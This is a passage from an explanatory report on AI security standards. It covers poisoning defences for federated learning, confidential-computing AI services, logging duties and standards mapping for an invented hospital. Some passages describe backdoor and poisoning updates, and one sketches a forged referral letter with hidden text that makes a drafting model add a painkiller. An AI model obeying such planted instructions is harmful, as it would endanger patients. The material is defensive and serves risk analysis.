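If the retailers agree on a limit of 10, C is no longer allowed to send 100. The server cannot check this directly, so C has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a number meets a condition without revealing the number.

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) built *Armadillo*, a system that does this. Clients encrypt their updates and prove that the updates are within the limit. The server removes clients whose proofs fail, and a randomly chosen committee of clients helps it decrypt only the total of the remaining clients' updates.

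For an update of about 1,000 numbers, each client needed roughly 1.1 seconds of computing and sent 166 kilobytes. For about 16,000 numbers, it needed 15 seconds and sent 660 kilobytes. In simulations with 1,000 clients, one aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds. ACORN-robust, an earlier system with similar protection, would have taken at least 203 to 341 seconds, mainly because it needs 9 to 13 rounds of messages instead of three. Ma and colleagues estimated some of ACORN-robust's computing time because its designers had not implemented it.

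These are small models. If the time kept growing in proportion to model size, a client would need about 15 minutes per round for a million parameters and more than ten days for a billion. The retailers could probably accept this delay for a small filter but not for a whole language model.

A limit also allows some harmful updates. With a limit of 10, C could send −10, which would change the total from 16 to −3. One site among a thousand would have far less influence, but it could still try to plant a backdoor with updates of ordinary size. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attacks can get past such limits.

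A lower limit restricts attackers more but also affects honest sites. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped almost all attacks that relied on magnified updates. That limit would also shrink a tenth of honest updates, which might come from the retailers with the most unusual applicants.

The privacy proof for Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to infer private data from what it receives. A server that deviates from the protocol might still learn individual updates.

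#### Use an average that tolerates outliers

The average of 2, 5 and 100 is about 36, but the median is 5. An aggregation rule based on medians therefore limits the damage from one extreme update.

Lesaignoux and colleagues use the direction of each update instead. They measure how closely it agrees with the combined update using cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server leaves out updates that score below a threshold and combines the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the rule correctly, so the retailers can check that it did not drop an update that met the threshold or change the combined result.

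In tests against several poisoning attacks, the average loss of accuracy was below 4%, and generating and checking the proofs took minutes. The proofs hide the updates from the other retailers and the public, but the server has full access to every update. This design therefore suits a group that trusts the server's operator with confidential information but wants to check its calculations.

The method assumes that attackers control no more than half the sites, and an attacker can design an update to stay just above the threshold. The filter can also exclude honest sites. If one retailer receives most of its CVs in another language, its updates may point in a different direction and be rejected, and the shared model would then learn little about those applicants. The published proofs do not show which or how many updates the server rejected. This gives attackers less feedback, but an honest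 retailer also cannot learn from the proofs that its updates were never used.

#### Check the updates in protected hardware

The server can also use confidential computing, as the research system SEAR does, to decrypt and compare the updates without its operator seeing them, and release only the combined result. The checking program can use ordinary sorting and comparison, which avoids much of the computation needed to do the same work on encrypted numbers.

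Swift, the bank messaging network, combined federated learning with confidential computing in a fraud detection project, according to its partner Google Cloud. Swift worked with 13 banks and used ten million artificial transactions. Payment Expert reported in *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025) that the resulting models were twice as effective at spotting fraud as models trained on one bank's data. The result is promising for fraud detection, but it does not measure resistance to poisoning, and artificial transactions may be easier to classify than real ones.

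Participants in such a system need suitable processors and someone to check the program that runs inside them. They also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The outlier check works no better than it would on an ordinary server, so a carefully designed backdoor may still get past it.

#### Vet the participants

Three retailers training a shared model can find out much more about each other than the maker of a phone keyboard can about millions of users. Before letting another company join, they could ask for its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, its data provenance records and the results of recent poisoning tests. The contract could allow an audit if the model started behaving strangely.

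*Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a research review, recommends clearly defining who controls access to the network, approves model updates and responds to security problems. It also calls for training logs. Participants need protection from the coordinator too, because it sends them software to run beside their private data. *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis* describes a hospital project in which the participants had to approve an algorithm before it could run at any site.

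Most of the cost is staff time. The Cancer AI Alliance spent a year building its platform before it began testing eight projects with data from four cancer centres, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. The remaining risk is that a trustworthy partner gets hacked or unknowingly trains on poisoned data, and the masks would then hide its update like any other.

For the three retailers, vetting is probably the best place to start, because masks give such a small group only weak protection. They could then add size limits, which are practical for a small filter. The contract should also settle who retrains the shared model when an applicant to one retailer asks for erasure, since all three will have copies.

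### Five drug companies train a shared model

In October 2025, the Berlin company Apheris announced that five pharmaceutical companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, would use its platform to train OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, on their confidential data. Science News covered the announcement in *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

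The companies adapted a public version of the model using 20,167 private protein structures, which stayed on their own systems. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, training took less than ten weeks. The participants own the finished model, and contracts separate the intellectual property they brought to the project from what the project produced.

Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* gives results for 1,056 structures that the model had not seen in training:

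| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality predictions of where molecules meet | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| Correct predictions of how a small molecule sits in a protein | 28.9% | 46.8% |

These improvements are large, but the figures come from the company selling the platform. They also don't separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of training on any private data. To measure the difference, each company would need to compare the shared model with one trained only on its own structures. The project is better evidence that competitors can cooperate than that federated learning protects patients, because protein structures are trade secrets rather than personal data.

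The Brazilian study *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared shared models with local ones, using data on 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals. AUC measured how well the models distinguished patients who died from those who survived. Federated learning raised AUC by an average of 0.060 for a small neural network but only 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The gains were clearest at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The retail chain, with 20,000 applicants a year, might therefore gain almost nothing from sharing a simple ranking formula, but it could gain a lot from sharing its filter, which has only 20 examples.

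Training across real sites can also be slow. According to *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, Schoenpflug and colleagues' experiments in a melanoma study took several days because the sites had large volumes of image data and unequal computing resources. Setting up the network, coordinating tasks and logging the experiments also took considerable effort.

### Advice from ISO/IEC and ETSI

Annex C of ISO/IEC 27090 covers federated learning, but public descriptions such as ISO27001security's give only the annex's title. The retailers would have to buy the standard to learn whether the annex explains how to check hidden updates. The standard's general advice on poisoning and membership inference is relevant either way.

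ETSI's technical report TR 104 225, on privacy in AI systems, is free. In it, ETSI (2024) divides federated learning into three phases and describes the threats in each:

- Before training, sites may have mislabelled data or malicious operators, so their data and behaviour need auditing.
- During training, a malicious site can manipulate its update, the server can try to infer private data, and an outsider can intercept or alter updates on the way. ETSI says that protecting the transfer may be necessary.
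- After training, attackers can try to fool the finished model or extract private information from it.

ETSI also points out that encryption can keep the training data secret during the calculation but does not limit what the finished model reveals. The retailers would therefore need to test their filter for leaks even if nobody could read their updates.

Prio, a system described in the report, comes close to reconciling privacy with checks on participants. Each participant splits its number into random pieces and sends each piece to a different server. With two servers, a site could send 5 by giving 41 to one and −36 to the other. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and adding the servers' subtotals gives the overall total. The servers can also jointly check that the hidden numbers are valid. This approach can be faster than using one server, but Ma and colleagues warn that it fails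 if the servers share their pieces, which is hard to rule out when one organisation runs them all.

The report does not discuss how to combine secure aggregation with poisoning checks in federated learning. It closes with more general recommendations to review how algorithms transform data, make them more transparent, test their effects on consumers and get legal advice. One clause lists federated learning as an anonymisation technique, but a later clause describes attacks that reconstruct the raw data during training. The retailers should not rely on the first clause to claim that their updates are anonymous.

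### Standards for the cryptography

ISO/IEC has separate standards for the main cryptographic methods:

| Method | What it allows | Published | In drafting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | Several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs | ISO/IEC 4922-1 (2023), general concepts; ISO/IEC 4922-2 (2024), methods that split data into random pieces | ISO/IEC 4922-3, methods that encrypt the steps of a calculation |
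| Homomorphic encryption | A server calculates with numbers it cannot read | ISO/IEC 18033-6 (2019), two schemes that can add encrypted numbers | ISO/IEC 28033 series, schemes that allow more general calculations |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Someone proves a statement without revealing the data behind it | ISO/IEC 9798-5 (2009), for proving identity | ISO/IEC 27565, guidance on using the proofs for privacy |

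The drafts may have advanced since then, so the retailers should check ISO's catalogue before naming one in a contract.

The two schemes in ISO/IEC 18033-6 can calculate the total of 16, but on their own they can't check whether an encrypted update is above 10. More general schemes can make such comparisons but need much more computing power. A supplier that advertises "standardised homomorphic encryption" may therefore be able to hide the retailers' updates but not check them for poisoning.

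## Confidential computing: private processing and the duty to keep logs

A company can encrypt data when it stores or sends it, but most AI models have to work on the decrypted text. Confidential computing protects the data during this step by processing it in hardware that even the server's operator should not be able to see inside. This can conflict with security standards and laws that expect operators to keep records of what their AI systems do.

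Suppose the retail chain wants to give its staff an assistant that answers questions about sick leave. Employees may mention illnesses they don't want their employer or the assistant's vendor to know about, so a service whose conversations neither can read would be attractive.

Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta published the design of a similar service for WhatsApp in June 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute that November.

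### How a private request works

1. The processor isolates an area of the server. Meta uses a confidential virtual machine, a software-based computer that the processor walls off from the server's main operating system and its administrators.
2. The processor encrypts the area's memory and keeps the keys to itself. Someone who copied the contents of the memory chips would get only encrypted data.
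3. The hardware produces a remote attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in the area.
4. The user's device checks the attestation. If the software is on the approved list, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected area can read it.
5. The model answers, and the software deletes the request and the response from the server.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the attestation. When the virtual machine starts, a security chip calculates a hash of the first layer of software. That layer checks the hash of the next one before loading it, and so on up to the application. The user's phone then sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the security chip signs a report that covers the software's hash, the random number and the public key. The phone checks the signature and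 looks for proof that an outside company, Cloudflare, has recorded the software in a log.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. Including the public key stops the operator from showing the phone a genuine report and then substituting its own key.

In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device releases the key to a request only to servers whose attested software matches a release in a public log. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which Google's internal systems check each server and give a secret key to those that pass, and the user's device checks that the server has that key. The user therefore relies more on the company's own checks than in Apple's design.

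Servers often keep data to save time, so deletion takes some care. Meta turns off a cache that the model could reuse between requests, so the phone must resend the conversation history with each request. Apple's servers create new disk encryption keys whenever they restart, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable.

All three companies send requests through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, at least while the service is selecting a server. They also use anonymous credentials to check that a request is authorised without learning who sent it. These measures make it hard for an attacker who has taken over one server to direct a particular person's requests to it.

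### The services compared

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company extended the service to Google's data centres in June 2026. The table compares that version with the earlier services.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | Apple's own chips | Software images of every production release | Logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance |
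| Meta, 2025 | AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs | Program files, for eligible researchers; not the models or system prompts | Approved log messages, counters and limited diagnostics |
| Google, 2025 | AMD processors, Google's AI chips | Hashes of program files and a summary of an outside audit | Anonymous statistics; nothing else leaves by default |
| Apple on Google Cloud, 2026 | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs, Google's security chip | All program files, once Apple publishes them | Apple applies the same privacy requirements as in 2024 |

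Apple lets outsiders check the most. In November 2025, Google was still planning to let experts inspect its attestations, though it may have done so since. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private chatbot that uses the same system as its WhatsApp service, according to PPC Land (2026).

Apple has also proposed four levels of security for cloud AI, which Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises. Level 0 relies mainly on the operator's policies. Level 1 adds an isolated system that outsiders can audit, and Level 2 adds public verification and protection against the targeting of individuals. Level 3 also defends against sophisticated hardware attacks. Buyers can use the levels to decide what to ask providers, but Apple has a commercial interest here because it sells devices partly on privacy.

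Memory encryption can also leave parts of a system unencrypted. Meta acknowledges that its NVIDIA Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta relies partly on the chips' packaging and the speed of the links to make interception difficult. Google Cloud says that Apple's service on its platform uses newer Blackwell GPUs, which Meta says can encrypt the links.

### What the logging rules ask for

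Provision 5.4.2-1 of ETSI EN 304 223 requires logs of system and user actions for security compliance, incident investigations and fixing vulnerabilities. It does not require the logs to include the text of prompts or answers, so a log without content could meet it, at least on a literal reading. The next provision recommends analysing the logs to make sure that the model still produces the desired outputs, which is difficult if the logs contain no outputs.

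Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers of these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An assistant that only explains the sick-leave policy is probably not high-risk, but the chain's ranking system is.

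Article 12 does not list the data that most high-risk systems must record, but it requires logs for remote biometric identification to include the input data that led to a match. A service that deleted every image after answering could not meet that requirement.

A private service can still log a lot, so privacy alone would be a weak reason for the chain to leave ISO/IEC 42001's control on event logs out of its Statement of Applicability.

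Abuse detection is less formal but just as important to an operator. The company behind an ordinary chatbot can read a suspicious conversation and block the account, but the operator of a private service shouldn't be able to see the conversation or identify the user.

### What a service can log without content

| Record | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and type of request | A question at 14:05 that ended without an error | Was the assistant working? |
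| Software version | The hash of the release that answered | Did a faulty update handle the question? |
| Access decisions | A refused credential or an administrator's login to the server | Did someone try to get in? |
| Counts | Requests, errors and blocked answers per hour | Did errors rise after an update? |
| Activity outside the protected area | A new program or hardware device on the server | Did someone tamper with the machine? |

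Logs can easily include content by accident. For example, a program that crashes while reading a message may copy part of it into an error report. Meta therefore exports a text log message only if it matches an approved pattern. The filter is part of the attested software, so Meta can't change it without changing the software's hash. Engineers can export any log they need to diagnose startup problems before a virtual machine creates the encryption keys for its first user. The virtual machine can't return to that phase later.

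Apple left out general-purpose logging altogether. It has also published the source code of the program that filters its logs, as SecurityWeek reported.

Even a count can reveal what someone asked about. If only one employee uses the assistant between 14:00 and 14:05, and the counter for "questions about mental health" rises by one, anyone who sees the counter and knows who was using the assistant can tell that the employee asked about mental health. Meta limits how finely it measures system resource use, and Google uses differential privacy for some statistics. The chain should also avoid counters for sensitive subjects unless many people use the service in each period.

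### What nobody can investigate afterwards

Suppose an employee complains that the assistant told them to stop taking a medicine. The log shows a request at 14:05, the software version and a normal response, but not whether the assistant gave that advice or the employee misunderstood it. Engineers can put the same question to the same version, but they may get a different answer because language models' answers often vary.

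Prompt injection is also difficult to trace. If the employee had pasted in a document with hidden instructions, the log would look the same. The security team would need the document to find out what happened. They also couldn't search other requests for the same instructions to see who else was affected.

After a break-in, the chain may not know which employees to warn. Deletion at least limits the damage, because an intruder can't read requests that the server handled before the break-in. A service that receives 100,000 requests a day and takes ten seconds to answer each one has, on average, about 12 requests in memory at any moment. If it kept the text for a week, an intruder could find 700,000 requests.

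The chain can still monitor quality by sending its own test questions, for example the same 200 every day, and comparing the answers. This would reveal many faulty updates without exposing employees' questions, but it would miss problems that occur only with questions nobody thought to test.

### Ways to keep some of the evidence

#### Logs that only the customer can read

The software inside the protected area could encrypt a full record with the customer's key before sending it out. The vendor could store the record for six months without being able to read it, and the customer could decrypt it after a complaint.

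This would work well for the chain's ranking system, because the chain already has the CVs and receives the scores. It could keep the log on its own servers, with the vendor storing nothing. The AI Act's duty to keep logs would then fall mainly on the chain, since it would control them.

It works less well for the sick-leave assistant, because the employee wants privacy from the chain too. The employee would have to hold the key, and could lose it or refuse to open the record. The chain could split the key so that opening a record requires both the employee and a staff representative, but it would have to tell employees this before they used the assistant.

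Meta offers a simpler version that lets WhatsApp users create a report on their phone with the messages it sent to the service, the responses and the attestations. This could help someone prove what the service told them, but the feature is off by default. The report also uses the latest available messages and leaves out deleted ones, so it may not match what the model originally read.

#### Short retention

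A service could keep the text for, say, seven days and a log without the text for six months. The security team could then investigate problems reported within that week. However, the vendor could no longer promise to delete everything after answering, and the stored text would attract attackers. Seven days would also be too short if a high-risk system needed the full text to meet its record-keeping duties.

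A better choice for the sick-leave assistant might be to save a conversation only if the employee presses a "report a problem" button. Employees would then decide which conversations to share, but the chain would still learn nothing about harmful answers that people trusted and never reported.

#### Automated checks inside the protected area

A second model can check requests and answers before anything leaves the protected area. It could block a dangerous answer and export only a daily count of blocked answers. The files that Meta loads into its protected area include thresholds and a database for "integrity checks", although Meta does not explain what the checks detect. Meta also hides the amount of traffic to models that classify messages, because it might reveal the models' decisions.

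Staff can review these decisions only if the user shares the conversation. If the check wrongly blocks every question about insulin, the operator may see only a small rise in the count. The operator should therefore test the check on invented conversations and give users a way to appeal.

Rate limits help with some kinds of abuse. Google issues anonymous tokens that cap each device's use of the service without revealing whose device it is.

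For the sick-leave assistant, the chain could combine automated checks, a reporting button and logs without content. A system that makes decisions about people needs a fuller record, which the customer should hold if possible.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers published several attacks on protected hardware in 2025. In WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the attacker places a small device called an interposer between the server's memory and the rest of the machine, which requires physical access to the server.

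The attacks exploit how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the key. TEE.fail uses these repetitions to work out secrets, while Battering RAM makes several addresses point to the same location in memory.

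WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the attacks to DDR5, which newer servers use. It could extract a key used for Intel's attestations, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). With such a key, an attacker could sign a false attestation and cause a user's device to send data to an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor's protected area.

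AMD replied that it had no plans to address TEE.fail because its protection doesn't cover physical attacks, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel (2025) also said that physical attacks are out of scope. The researchers recommended software changes, though these would probably be expensive. A full solution requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so companies can't fix the problem by installing an update. As of October 2025, there was no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

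*TEE Anchor* argues that well-guarded data centres are more resistant to these attacks. Guards help against outside intruders, but they work for the operator, and confidential computing is supposed to protect users from the operator too. A dishonest employee with access to the servers might be able to install an interposer. The manufacturers' position therefore does not fully support the claim that "not even the operator" can read the data.

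*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a 2026 attack that used software alone, without an interposer, to extract a secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The processor combines this secret with the versions of its security software to create the key that signs attestations. An attacker with the secret could probably sign a report that falsely showed an outdated machine as fully up to date. The researchers demonstrated the attack on one generation of processors, so the chain should ask its vendor which generation it uses.

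Apple's latest design accounts for some of these risks. In its service on Google Cloud, Apple supplements confidential computing with other safeguards against people with privileged access to the servers. It keeps a permanent list of the hardware in use, and for the most sensitive components it bases attestation on security chips from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's key would still need to defeat another's protection. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

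Meta logs the identities of authorised servers, which should make it harder to use a key stolen from a chip bought elsewhere. But Meta says that defeating its attestation would require help from its hardware vendors, and the attacks in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is too optimistic.

### What an auditor can conclude from an attestation

If the signature is valid and nobody has stolen the key, an attestation shows that a genuine chip reported a particular software version for a particular connection. The auditor can compare the hash with the public log to confirm that outside researchers inspected that version. The auditor can also check which log filter was running, because the filter is part of the attested software.

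An attestation does not show that the software works as promised, because a program that secretly saved every message would also have a valid hash. Someone has to read or test the program to check, and this may happen after people start using it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding it to the log.

An attestation also doesn't show that all the data stays inside the protected area. If web search is on, Meta's model can send out up to five plain-text queries of 100 characters for each prompt. The queries carry no user identity, but 500 characters could easily include a name and an illness. Users can see the queries afterwards and turn the search off. The chain should turn off web search for the sick-leave assistant unless employees need it.

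The auditor should also check the dates of any reviews. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's design, including its logs and metrics, but Meta has updated its technical paper twice since then and releases a new base image about once a week. Withdrawing a bad version can also take time. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, but each list's signature remains valid for 24 hours, so a malicious server might be able to keep using an old list until it expires.

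To audit the sick-leave assistant, the auditor would need attestations from many days, the inspection reports for the attested versions and an explanation of every kind of data that can leave. They should also make a test complaint about an answer and ask the chain to investigate it. This would show whether the logs are good enough for incident investigations, one of the purposes in provision 5.4.2-1.

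## Mapping the standards onto one system's existing requirements

An organisation that already follows several standards needs to know how much of a new one it has covered. It can find out by making a mapping, which labels the relationship between an item in one document and an item in another as, for example, "equal", "partly overlapping" or "none".

The example in this section is an invented hospital in the EU. It has an ISMS certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and a PIMS certified to ISO/IEC 27701, and it is about to deploy a vendor's language model that drafts discharge letters from patient records. A doctor corrects and signs each letter before it goes to the patient and the patient's family doctor. The hospital already has hundreds of security and privacy requirements and wants to write new ones for AI only where the existing ones are not enough.

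### Methods of mapping

#### Crosswalks

A crosswalk lists related items without explaining how they are related. NIST has published one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. For the outcome of monitoring AI systems in production, NIST lists the clause on monitoring and measurement and the guidance on operation and event logs. The hospital can use the crosswalk to find related passages, but not to determine whether meeting one text would satisfy the other.

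Some rows are less helpful. The row for the outcome on evaluating an AI system's security and resilience lists seven items, including roles and responsibilities, but neither verification and validation nor event logs. The crosswalk also contains labelling mistakes, such as calling item B.3.2 "AI roles and responsibilities" in one row and "Management review inputs" in another.

NIST made the crosswalk from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The published standard probably has the same technical content, but NIST is revising its own framework, so the half of the crosswalk that covers that framework may soon be out of date.

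#### Set-based mappings

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making more precise mappings. The final version, NIST IR 8477, came out in February 2024. One of its styles borrows five relations from set theory:

- Equal: A and B have the same content.
- Subset: B contains everything in A, and more.
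- Superset: A contains everything in B, and more.
- Intersects: A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks.
- No relationship: A and B do not overlap.

The person making the mapping also has to state whether they compared the two items' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. The choice can change the answer. For example, NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared word for word, but are equal when compared by meaning if both words refer to the same people.

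Set relations cannot show that two requirements conflict. Scarfone and colleagues offer another mapping style that records whether one item supports or contradicts another. It can also show whether the supporting item is an example, a necessary part or a prerequisite. The hospital needs both styles, because a rule to keep logs and a rule to delete patient data may overlap and still conflict.

Before starting, the hospital should write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it will compare, in which direction, and how complete it will be. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend mapping a small sample and asking other experts to review it, which helps catch one person's bias.

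#### Overlays

An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular use. NIST is writing a series of overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI. The outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) assumes that an organisation already has the catalogue's moderate set of controls in place. NIST matches known attacks on AI to controls, identifies those the organisation should already have, and tailors them.

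For least privilege, the tailored text explains that models and data pipelines, like people, should have only the access they need. All 11 sample controls in the outline get new explanations, and one also gets a new setting, but none gets a new requirement. This suggests that many familiar controls still work for AI if staff know how to apply them, although the sample is small and does not cover generative AI.

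The hospital would need the volume on generative AI, but NIST has not yet released a draft of it. NIST planned to release the first two volumes for comment by the end of June 2026. But NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October and still lists the January outline as the latest document. NIST renamed the project that day because a presidential order had told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST does not require organisations to use the overlays.

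NIST is also drafting a companion guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary version in December 2025.

The other main overlay on SP 800-53, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026), is for companies at the forefront of AI and describes protection against attackers with budgets of up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) chose an overlay partly because it shows what is new compared with existing controls. They put their rules on constructing secure buildings in a separate section because SP 800-53 had no direct equivalent. The hospital could copy the format, but not most of the measures. For example, a network with no outside connections would cut the hospital off from its vendor.

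#### Privacy engineering

The methods above compare documents. *Privacy Engineering* (Borovits, Tamburri and van den Heuvel, 2026), a review of 90 studies, explains that privacy engineering turns data protection principles into working systems and evidence. Two published ISO/IEC documents help with this.

ISO/IEC 27561, from March 2024, describes a method for turning the privacy principles in ISO/IEC 29100 into controls and functions. According to its preview, the method starts with an inventory of the information and the participants. The hospital might apply it to data minimisation like this:

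1. Principle: use no more personal data than necessary.
2. Control: send the model only the notes from the patient's current stay.
3. Function: software selects notes by admission number before anything leaves the hospital.
4. Test: create an invented patient with two stays and check that notes from the earlier one are not sent.

ISO/IEC TS 27564 gives guidance on using models for this work. A model here is a structured description of a system, such as a diagram of its data flows. ISO/IEC's *Privacy protection* (2025) presents such models as a "single source of truth" that engineers can use throughout the life cycle. If the vendor hired a new subcontractor, the hospital could update one diagram and use it to review the threats and the tests.

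### Where a three-way mapping breaks down

Many companies want one mapping that covers ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI framework and the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that such a mapping can save work but cannot remove three differences between the texts.

- Legal status: only the Act is binding, so a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not prove that a system complies with it.
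- Subject: the Act regulates AI systems and the companies responsible for them, NIST's framework covers risk management activities, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system.
- Risk: the Act assigns many systems to categories by their intended purpose, while NIST's framework has organisations assess risk in context. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as something the organisation assesses and keeps working to reduce.

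One company-wide control may therefore support several legal duties, and one duty may need several controls plus a record for the specific system.

Dhiman proposes a single register in which every control links to its sources and to the evidence that it works. The register has eight subject areas, such as data governance and human oversight, which should stay the same when deadlines or clauses change. It also keeps the three risk results separate, so a low internal risk score cannot hide that a system is legally high-risk.

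This is a sensible design, but Dhiman has not tested whether it saves any work. The two worked examples, on medical imaging and credit scoring, are illustrations rather than case studies. The mapping is also weak on human oversight. It matches the Act's article on the subject to "Annex A oversight controls" in ISO/IEC 42001, but none of the 38 controls has that name, so a hospital looking for a ready-made oversight control would not find one. NIST's crosswalk instead links human oversight to guidance on design processes, technical documentation and information for users.

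### The hospital's discharge letters

The analysis can follow the seven steps in the contents list of ISO/IEC TR 27563, *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases*, a technical report from May 2023: describe the ecosystem, assess the system, identify concerns, identify risks, choose controls, consider assurance and make a plan. The free preview gives only these headings, so the details below come from the invented example.

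#### Ecosystem

The hospital starts by following one letter from beginning to end. Its software collects the patient's notes, test results and any referral letters from other doctors, and sends them to the model on the vendor's servers. The model returns a draft, which a doctor edits and signs. The hospital then stores the letter in the patient's record and sends out copies.

The vendor is the developer and processes the data on the hospital's instructions. The hospital is the deployer and, under data protection law, the controller. Tracing where the letter goes also shows that the vendor rents its servers from a cloud provider, which is missing from the hospital's supplier list.

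#### Assessment

The hospital records its three risk results separately, as Dhiman suggests. The system is probably not high-risk under the AI Act if it only drafts letters for a doctor to check. If the vendor also intended it to recommend treatment, it might count as a medical device and could then be high-risk. The risk in context is still serious, because a wrong dose in a letter could put someone back in hospital. The risk to the hospital's own objectives is moderate, since doctors can write letters by hand if the system fails.

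Here the legal category is lower than the practical risk. A hospital that looked only at the Act could do too little testing.

#### Concerns

ISO/IEC TR 27563 treats security and privacy separately because the two analyses can differ. Suppose the software sends a patient's whole record to the model when the patient has only broken a wrist. The security team may find no problem, because an authorised doctor is using an encrypted connection, but the privacy team would see that psychiatric notes from 20 years ago are going to a company that does not need them.

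The security team worries about hidden instructions in outside documents, stolen passwords and an outage of the vendor's service on a busy day. The privacy team also worries that the vendor might train on the records or keep copies.

A draft that leaves out an allergy may fall outside both lists, because the omission can happen without an attack or a leak. The hospital passes that concern to the people doing its AI system impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001.

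#### Risks

The hospital discharges about 100 patients a day. In a trial on old records, 2% of the draft letters contained a wrong medicine or dose, and doctors noticed nine out of ten of these mistakes. At these rates, one wrong letter would go out every five days, or 73 a year.

A patient could also cause an error in the letter on purpose. They might bring a forged referral letter with hidden text instructing the model to add a strong painkiller to the list of medicines. If the doctor signed the new letter without noticing the addition, the patient could show it to another doctor and ask for a prescription.

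The hospital can greatly reduce both risks by having ordinary software copy the medicines from the prescribing system into the letter after the model has written the rest. The software can also flag any medicine in the model's text that is not on the copied list. The hospital should make this change before it buys a better filter for hidden text.

#### Controls

The hospital compares eight existing requirements with the AI standards so that its security and privacy officers know what work remains before the tool goes live. The table compares the results of carrying out each item, for this tool only. "Subset" means the hospital's rule covers only part of the AI provision.

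| Existing requirement | What the AI standards add | Match | Evidence needed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: staff and software get only the access they need, after a risk assessment | EN 304 223 requires this for an AI system's permissions on other systems | Superset | A failed attempt to open payroll files from the tool's account | The tool can misuse access that it does need |
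| Input validation: check the type and size of every file | ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on prompt injection | Intersects | Results for test referrals with hidden instructions | No filter catches every attack |
| Retention: delete temporary copies of patient data after seven days | EN 304 223 requires secure deletion of data and configuration when a system retires | Intersects | A search for an expired test draft in every place that stores drafts | The provision sets no period for keeping drafts |
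| Erasure: answer requests within one month and delete the data where the law requires it | The draft of ISO/IEC 27091 covers attacks on trained models but has no adequate answer on erasure | None found | The vendor's training records and a contract that bans training on patient data | Deletion would not reach a model trained on the data by mistake |
| Logging: record who opens each patient's file | EN 304 223 requires logs of system and user actions | Subset | A log that follows one letter from request to signature | The log may not show why the draft was wrong |
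| Suppliers: contracts include security terms and name subcontractors | ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on whether a supplier's AI fits the organisation's approach | Intersects | A signed contract and test results for the version in use | The hospital cannot inspect the model |
| Change control: test and approve changes before release | EN 304 223 requires testing before deployment and a warning to users before model updates | Intersects | A test report and a message to doctors, both dated before the update | The vendor could change the model without telling the hospital |
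| Incident response: write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | EN 304 223 requires the same | Equal | Notes from an exercise involving wrong letters | The current plan covers only stolen data and system failures |

The last row shows that an equal match can still leave work to do. The hospital's rule and the AI provision require the same thing, but the hospital wrote its plan before it had a system that could produce 100 faulty letters in a day. It needs to add that scenario to the plan, but it does not need a new rule.

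To close the change control gap, the contract should require the vendor to give 14 days' notice of a new model version and keep the old one available, so that the hospital can run its tests and return to the old version if they fail.
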